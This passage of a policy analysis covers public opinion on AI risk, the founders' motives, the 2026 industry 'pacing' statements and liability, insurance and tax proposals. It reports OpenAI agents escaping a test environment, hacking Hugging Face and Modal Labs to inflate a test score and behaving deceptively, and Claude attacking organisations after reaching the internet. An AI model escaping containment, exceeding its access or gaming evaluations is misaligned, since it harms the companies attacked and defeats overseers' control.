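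The preference for slowing down is closer to the careful development that Roussel and colleagues call a pause than to the position of ControlAI and MIRI, who want nobody to build superintelligence. That position appears to have less support when people can choose a milder policy.

### Experiments on the warnings themselves

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments on how warnings about extinction affect people's opinions. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi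 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These increases are about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

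Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Even after reading the extinction headlines, participants still thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. They read only five headlines, so the small effect is not surprising. Hoes and Gilardi describe no later follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

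A longer encounter may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

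Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. We can infer little about the general public from this result, though it is plausible that newcomers are the easiest to persuade.

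The effects of a single conversation tend to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments, unrelated to AI risk, in which AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to change people's political opinions and, separately, to win donations for a charity. When researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 14 percent of its original size, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If the effects of warnings about AI fade as quickly, campaigns will have to keep repeating them.

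The messenger may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans used dials to rate messages about AI. The July script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

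This is a promising lead, but focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. Campaigners also cannot produce incidents, only publicise them. An incident may affect focus group participants, who have to listen to an account of it, much more than it affects a country where most people never hear the details.

### Jobs, children and electricity bills

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about people's other reasons to dislike AI instead of extinction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person completed 15 rounds, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, those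 about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives. They also point out that Americans rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

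Their test has two weaknesses as a guide to action. It ranked messages only against each other, so even the worst of the six themes could persuade many people. Participants also only said what would move them to act, and did not have to act. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular message may therefore not produce many letters to Congress. The test also predates the incidents of 2026, which gave people a concrete example of an AI system out of control.

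Worry about jobs has grown even when general concern has not. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Semafor reports a poll by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten respondents expected fewer jobs within a decade. In the same poll, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

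It is hard to attribute the demand for regulation to extinction warnings. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Engagious's participants supported six specific policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

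A coalition of people with different worries can still pass a law. But voters who mainly fear for their jobs might be satisfied with help for displaced workers, and parents with limits on chatbots for children. Neither policy would do much to discourage a company from building superintelligence.

Local opposition to data centres raises the same problem. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard. As a reason, 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use.

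Residents do act on these objections. In August 2025, after a local campaign about water and power, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre, but the developer kept planning to build it outside the city limits. A refusal like this can raise costs and cause delay, but the company's demand has not changed if it would still build with a permit. A quieter data centre with its own power supply would resolve most of the neighbours' complaints.

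### Worried users

More than a billion people use AI, and many Americans use it despite worrying about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48 percent of daily users. The share of Americans who said they were angry about it rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

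Political action is a better test of the campaigns than continued use of AI, because one customer who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and makes almost no difference to whether anyone builds superintelligence. A person can consistently use AI at work and vote for strict limits on it, much as a driver can support a carbon tax. Sceptics can still reasonably take continued use as a sign that concern is shallow, since people who feared for their lives might be expected to cancel. Continued use also shows that the warnings have not reduced demand among customers, whose payments help fund the next systems.

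### The 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, had $140 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It wanted lighter regulation, while rival groups supported candidates who favoured regulation.

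The primaries had mixed results. Brown (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent millions in Illinois in March and mostly lost, although candidates backed by Leading the Future usually won elsewhere. In June Alex Bores, who had made AI safety central to his campaign, lost a Democratic primary in New York to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against seeing this result as a simple victory for the industry's money, and says the spending had made AI a more visible issue. A month later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

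One reason is the advertising. The Arizona Capitol Times reports that most ads in a library of more than 175 paid for by these groups did not discuss AI. Voters who heard nothing about a candidate's position on AI could hardly vote on it. The industry evidently did not expect to win votes by praising its product, which suggests that it took public concern seriously.

The results from 3 November are just as hard to interpret. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's donations, lists Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican who received $146,751 from AI companies and executives and lost, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who received $108,887 and won. Nunn's district already leaned Democratic and Johnson's was safely Republican, so both results were to be expected even without AI money. To find an effect of the warnings, researchers would have to compare similar districts where voters heard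 different amounts about AI.

Voters who did care had no obvious party to choose. In Labow's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### Majorities without a law

ControlAI assumes in its plan that voters and lawmakers have to understand the danger before a ban is possible. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that people aware of the extinction risk in its earlier studies often supported strong regulation, such as a government-imposed pause. This does not show that awareness causes the support, because people who already distrust AI may pay more attention to its dangers.

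So far, majority support has produced only modest laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable their systems may become. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Congress has not passed the Sanders–Casar bill. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Yet they also report that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI, and that even leaders of AI companies have asked for time to let regulation catch up.

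Trippenbach and colleagues have a good explanation for this gap. When voters consider an issue less important than others, politicians and interest groups decide it mostly among themselves. In their 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A politician can safely ignore a majority of 64 percent if few of those people will change their vote. On this account, a smaller number of voters who would vote against a candidate over AI matters more than another poll showing that most people want a slowdown.

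The campaigns must also answer the arguments of regulation's opponents in front of those voters. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the opponents' case that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and helping small businesses, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and lose ground to China. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups shared the worry about China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so their objection was often to stopping alone.

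Party loyalty may become a bigger obstacle. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. Conservatives' concern barely changed over three years of warnings and incidents, and practically all the growth was among liberals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

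This division probably has causes other than who has heard the warnings. In the Rutgers survey in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. Since then a Republican president has championed the industry, which may have influenced what supporters of both parties think of it.

The partisan split is still far from complete. In Labow's poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority. Campaigners who want a federal law need to keep the support of those Republicans, because a bill backed only by Democrats would almost certainly fail while Trump can veto it.

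## AI developers who accept the danger and keep building

Most voters have heard of superintelligence only in the past few years, if at all. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the argument for fearing it before they had built anything, and they started the companies anyway, partly because they were afraid of it.

### What the founders said

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

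Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Altman's email became public when Musk later sued him.

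Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, then left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, was working on AI's risks by 2016, and wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could therefore reduce the danger from the whole industry.

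Altman has given much of the credit for this history to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants nobody to build superintelligence. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but his claim about DeepMind is easy to believe, because Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky helped found.

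### Did the fear create the companies?

In all three cases a founder's concern is on record before the company existed or soon after, so nobody invented it years later to improve the company's image. The founders also had other motives. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since he was young, Amodei hoped to cure diseases, and Altman and Musk distrusted Google. A stated concern for safety also helps companies recruit. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

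Other companies would probably have built powerful AI without these three. Google and Facebook both had large AI research groups by 2013, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. But they might have moved more slowly, since Google hurried to release its own chatbot after OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. The founders' fear therefore probably had more effect on who leads the race and when it began than on whether it happened at all.

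A warning also seems to have increased demand in Altman's case. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous and concluded that he should help build it, much as Frisch and Peierls had urged Britain to build a bomb because Germany might.

### "Better us than them"

The developers argue that no single company can prevent powerful AI, because several others have the money and skill to build it. Some will be more careful than others, which affects how likely a catastrophe is, and if the careful people all refuse to take part, the careless ones will build it without them. They also argue that only companies with the most advanced models can study how those models go wrong, and that governments are more likely to listen to a company with a leading product than to a critic without one. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, adds that abandoning AI would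 mean giving up its benefits.

He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic is meant to show that responsible practices are compatible with success, so that other companies copy them. He insists that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices as a result. This is a plausible way to spread good practices, but the only evidence for it is his own recollection, and he has an interest in defending the strategy.

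Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument for speed. He concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Critics think this acceleration outweighs the benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too. He believes even the best company's precautions are far from sufficient, and if so, getting others to copy them does little to offset the acceleration. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company could set an example from second place.

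A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a careless company is certain to win the race and has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company with a 10 percent risk joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds three percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 20.5 percent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. If its rivals also copy enough of its practices to cut their own risk by four points, the overall risk returns to 17.5 percent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the real companies.

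In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's, extra competitors make the race more dangerous, which supports the critics' view that joining it adds to the danger. But neither model includes a company whose example makes the others safer, so both leave out the benefit that Amodei claims.

The history also raises a problem for the argument. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AI, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build AI in their own way. Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new company could present itself as the careful one. They cannot all have been right, but each founder who believed it had what Tan calls a "saviour premium", an extra reason to be first.

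### The alarm of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that escaped AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

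A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

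Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so OpenAI could support the idea without changing its plans. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

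Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told TIME he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he could not stop the work by leaving, just as Joseph Rotblat could not when he left the Manhattan Project in 1944.

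Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. The OpenAI incident had also convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments try to include China.

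Amodei had known the arguments about superintelligence for a decade, and he changed his position because of something he could observe. Altman and Coxon gave similar reasons. If they described their motives correctly, the incident and the faster progress made the danger seem close, while more education about a theory they already accepted would have done little.

The other companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller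 competitors.

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later the chief executives appealed again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks objected that big companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but the makers of small custom models could not. He has a point about costs, but it is a reason to exempt small models, which a law about the most advanced ones could do.

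### What the companies changed

Anthropic changed the most. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the steps that Amodei announced on 30 November:

- The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.
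- It moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

These are changes in policy as well as attitude, and some must have cost money. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and if the lead is three months, he is giving up half of it. But Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its models from theft, which is also in its commercial interest. A company that pauses a release can still use the model internally to speed up research. The waiting period does address internal use, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to require.

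Anthropic also went ahead with its stock market listing in November. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf had predicted the conflict in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he remarked that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company the way bank supervisors do, because supervisors can call on a government to impose penalties.

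OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing beyond 2026, saying the company had a lot of safety work to do and could do it better while private. OpenAI paused training in July, and Fortune reported that it did so again in September after its agents escaped a second time. OpenAI made these pauses in response to particular failures and did not slow its long-term research plan. In the same month that Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei says automated research made progress dangerously fast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

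OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing", which the July signatories used. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The three are parties to the dispute and acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. Even so, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement, and a company that wanted to act on their concern would have reason to reassure them.

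Google DeepMind shows little sign of a change. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance.

The warnings and the incident changed some release dates, staff assignments and training schedules, but no leading company gave up the goal of building much more capable AI. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the AI companies, the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria had no product, investors or close rivals.

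### Why one company does not stop alone

If one company stopped, its competitors would remain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, stopping alone does little for safety even when there are only two rivals. With four or five competitors, one company's withdrawal could have even less effect, and its researchers might move to the remaining companies. The July signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

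The companies' behaviour fits the problem of trust in that model. They took limited steps alone and asked for a law to impose the expensive ones on everybody. But a company that wanted credit for caution and expected Congress to do nothing could also act this way. Political spending is one way to distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI looks worse on this measure because Brockman was among the first backers in 2025 of Leading the Future, the political network that campaigns for lighter regulation.

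A leading company that stopped building and explained why might also influence governments far more than an essay does. No company has tried this, so the claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing is still an assumption, and it suits the people who make it.

Investors add to the pressure because they paid for expected growth. A company that has committed to enormous future spending, about $895 billion in Anthropic's case, also needs new products to pay for it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The proposal could be self-serving, since a slower race might protect the leader, but Anthropic's lead also meant that it had the most to lose by slowing down alone.

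Amodei would also slow American companies by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Under that rule, faster progress in China would leave less time for safety work, even if the danger had grown.

He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. Today's models are much more useful to study, so an extra year or two would be worth more. This is a reasonable argument about research, but by the time the models were worth studying, the companies had far more money, staff and investors depending on the next one.

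American competition law makes a joint slowdown risky too. On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's proposal, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would if they were competing, giving customers less for their money. The plaintiffs seek to represent paying subscribers across the country, and cite as evidence the public statements of 12 September and the employees' statement of July.

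To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. Similar announcements by rivals are not enough under American law, and a chief executive who publicly praises an essay has not obviously agreed to anything. If the subscribers can prove an agreement, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought cheap work would endanger the public. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to enable such talks between companies. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

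The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other about the pace of development. The subscribers do not object if a company slows down on its own, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The companies say they cannot slow down much on their own, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

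## Making advanced AI less profitable to build

AI companies say they cannot slow down much while their rivals keep going. A law that made dangerous projects less profitable would apply to all the companies in a country, so none of them would have to trust the others to slow down too. Governments could make developers pay for the harm they cause, require them to buy insurance, tax them, fine them or limit their profits.

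### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing.

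Investors are therefore paying for profits they expect later. Shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic hoped to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion, according to news reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). A law that reduced expected profits could lead investors to give such a company less money long before it paid any penalty. But the spending commitments make stopping harder, since a company that halts its next model may still have to pay for the data centres.

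### Why a company can ignore the worst outcomes

Suppose a project is worth $50 billion to a company and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion, twice what the project is worth. But if the company has $500 billion in assets, it can pay at most that much, so it expects to lose only 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion. It therefore builds the project, expecting to come out $45 billion ahead.

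In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil explains that if an accident would already bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be. To stop the hypothetical project, a government would have to raise the company's expected costs or reduce its expected gains by at least $45 billion.

### Liability for harm

Under American negligence law, an accident victim must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil explains that someone injured by an AI system must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system does not count. Similarly, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that ran the usual tests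 would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the tests were inadequate.

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to advanced AI. Deven Desai, another law professor, thinks the rule could cover a system that escapes from an isolated test environment. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), he adds that a plaintiff could cite the extraordinary risks that Anthropic described in its stock market filing. The rule excludes activities in common use, but Desai expects lawyers to reply that most people have no access to the systems that run out of control.

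Members of Congress proposed several changes in the autumn of 2026:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
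- Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

By early December, Congress had passed none of them. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, the draft could add a federal duty while removing stricter state rules.

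The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, then abandoned it because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). A broader directive on defective products will apply to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove fault, and courts may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one (Gibson Dunn, 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive*).

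This directive should give companies a reason to make chatbots safer, but it is poorly suited to superintelligence. It excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work, so it would offer little to the companies that AI agents hacked in 2026. It also applies only to products on the market, so it would not cover a developer that lost control of a model it used only internally.

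### Damages for near misses

Strict liability alone would not stop the hypothetical project, because the company still couldn't pay for the catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation for a victim's losses. If an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for having taken that risk as well as for the harm.

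Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate them, but the accident also reveals that the system deceives people in ways nobody intended. A system better at deception might have hidden this until it could do far more damage, and Weil would make the developer pay for that danger too.

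Suppose the invented project also has a 10 percent chance of such a near miss. If a court then took all of the company's $500 billion, the expected cost would be 0.1 × $500 billion = $50 billion, plus the $5 billion from the catastrophe itself. The total of $55 billion is more than the project is worth, so the company would not build it. If the chance of a near miss were 5 percent, the total would be $30 billion and the company would go ahead. Weil's proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, as he acknowledges.

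The incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses happen. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. But American law would not allow the damages Weil wants. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and none has based them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, so if a hack cost its victim $10 million, the punitive damages would probably have to stay below $100 million, not $500 billion. Weil accepts that legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

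Cristian Trout doubts that even large awards would work. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he argues that small harms that reliably accompany a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that damages for them would send developers a noisy signal. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a large one less likely, a problem that Weil recognises. Heavy damages would also give companies a reason to hide near misses like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

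### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could influence a company before anything went wrong. Weil wants to require developers to have liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that doubted the system was safe could refuse cover or charge a high premium.

To stop the hypothetical project, the government would have to require about $4.5 trillion of insurance on top of the company's own assets. A fair premium would be 1 percent of that, or $45 billion. No insurance market could provide that much. American nuclear power plants must carry insurance, but their policies and a shared industry fund would pay only about $16 billion for an accident, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the operators' liability.

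Trout still regards nuclear power as a successful precedent. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he expects insurers to study the risks and encourage safer designs, though he doesn't think they can replace regulators. He wants governments to insure the losses that private insurers cannot, and to charge developers according to their risk. Weil rejects a liability limit like the nuclear industry's for AI, because a developer would have no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit.

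Estimating the risk may be even harder than raising the money. If an insurer thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the $45 billion premium would fall to $450 million and the company would build the AI. Insurers have no record of accidents with superintelligence that they could use to correct such a mistake. Neither American federal law nor EU law requires AI developers to buy this kind of insurance.

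### Taxes

A tax could also make developers pay for a product's danger before it causes an accident. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) propose a global tax that rises with an AI product's potential to help someone obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could lower its tax by adding safeguards, restricting access or contributing to work against proliferation.

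In the invented example, a tax on the expected harm that the company could not pay for would be 1 percent of $9.5 trillion, or $95 billion. The company would either stop the project or try to make it safer, since halving the risk would save it $47.5 billion.

A simple tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. An ordinary tax on profits would do even less to discourage the project. At a rate of 30 percent, the company would keep $35 billion of its $50 billion profit, so it would still have a strong financial incentive to build.

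Pan and Cheng concede that nobody can yet measure the weapons risk precisely. They expect a moderate tax would not hold back innovation. That should reassure the makers of safe products, but it also means the tax would not stop a company from building superintelligence. No government taxes AI according to its danger, and many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which makes AI cheaper to build.

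### Fines under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

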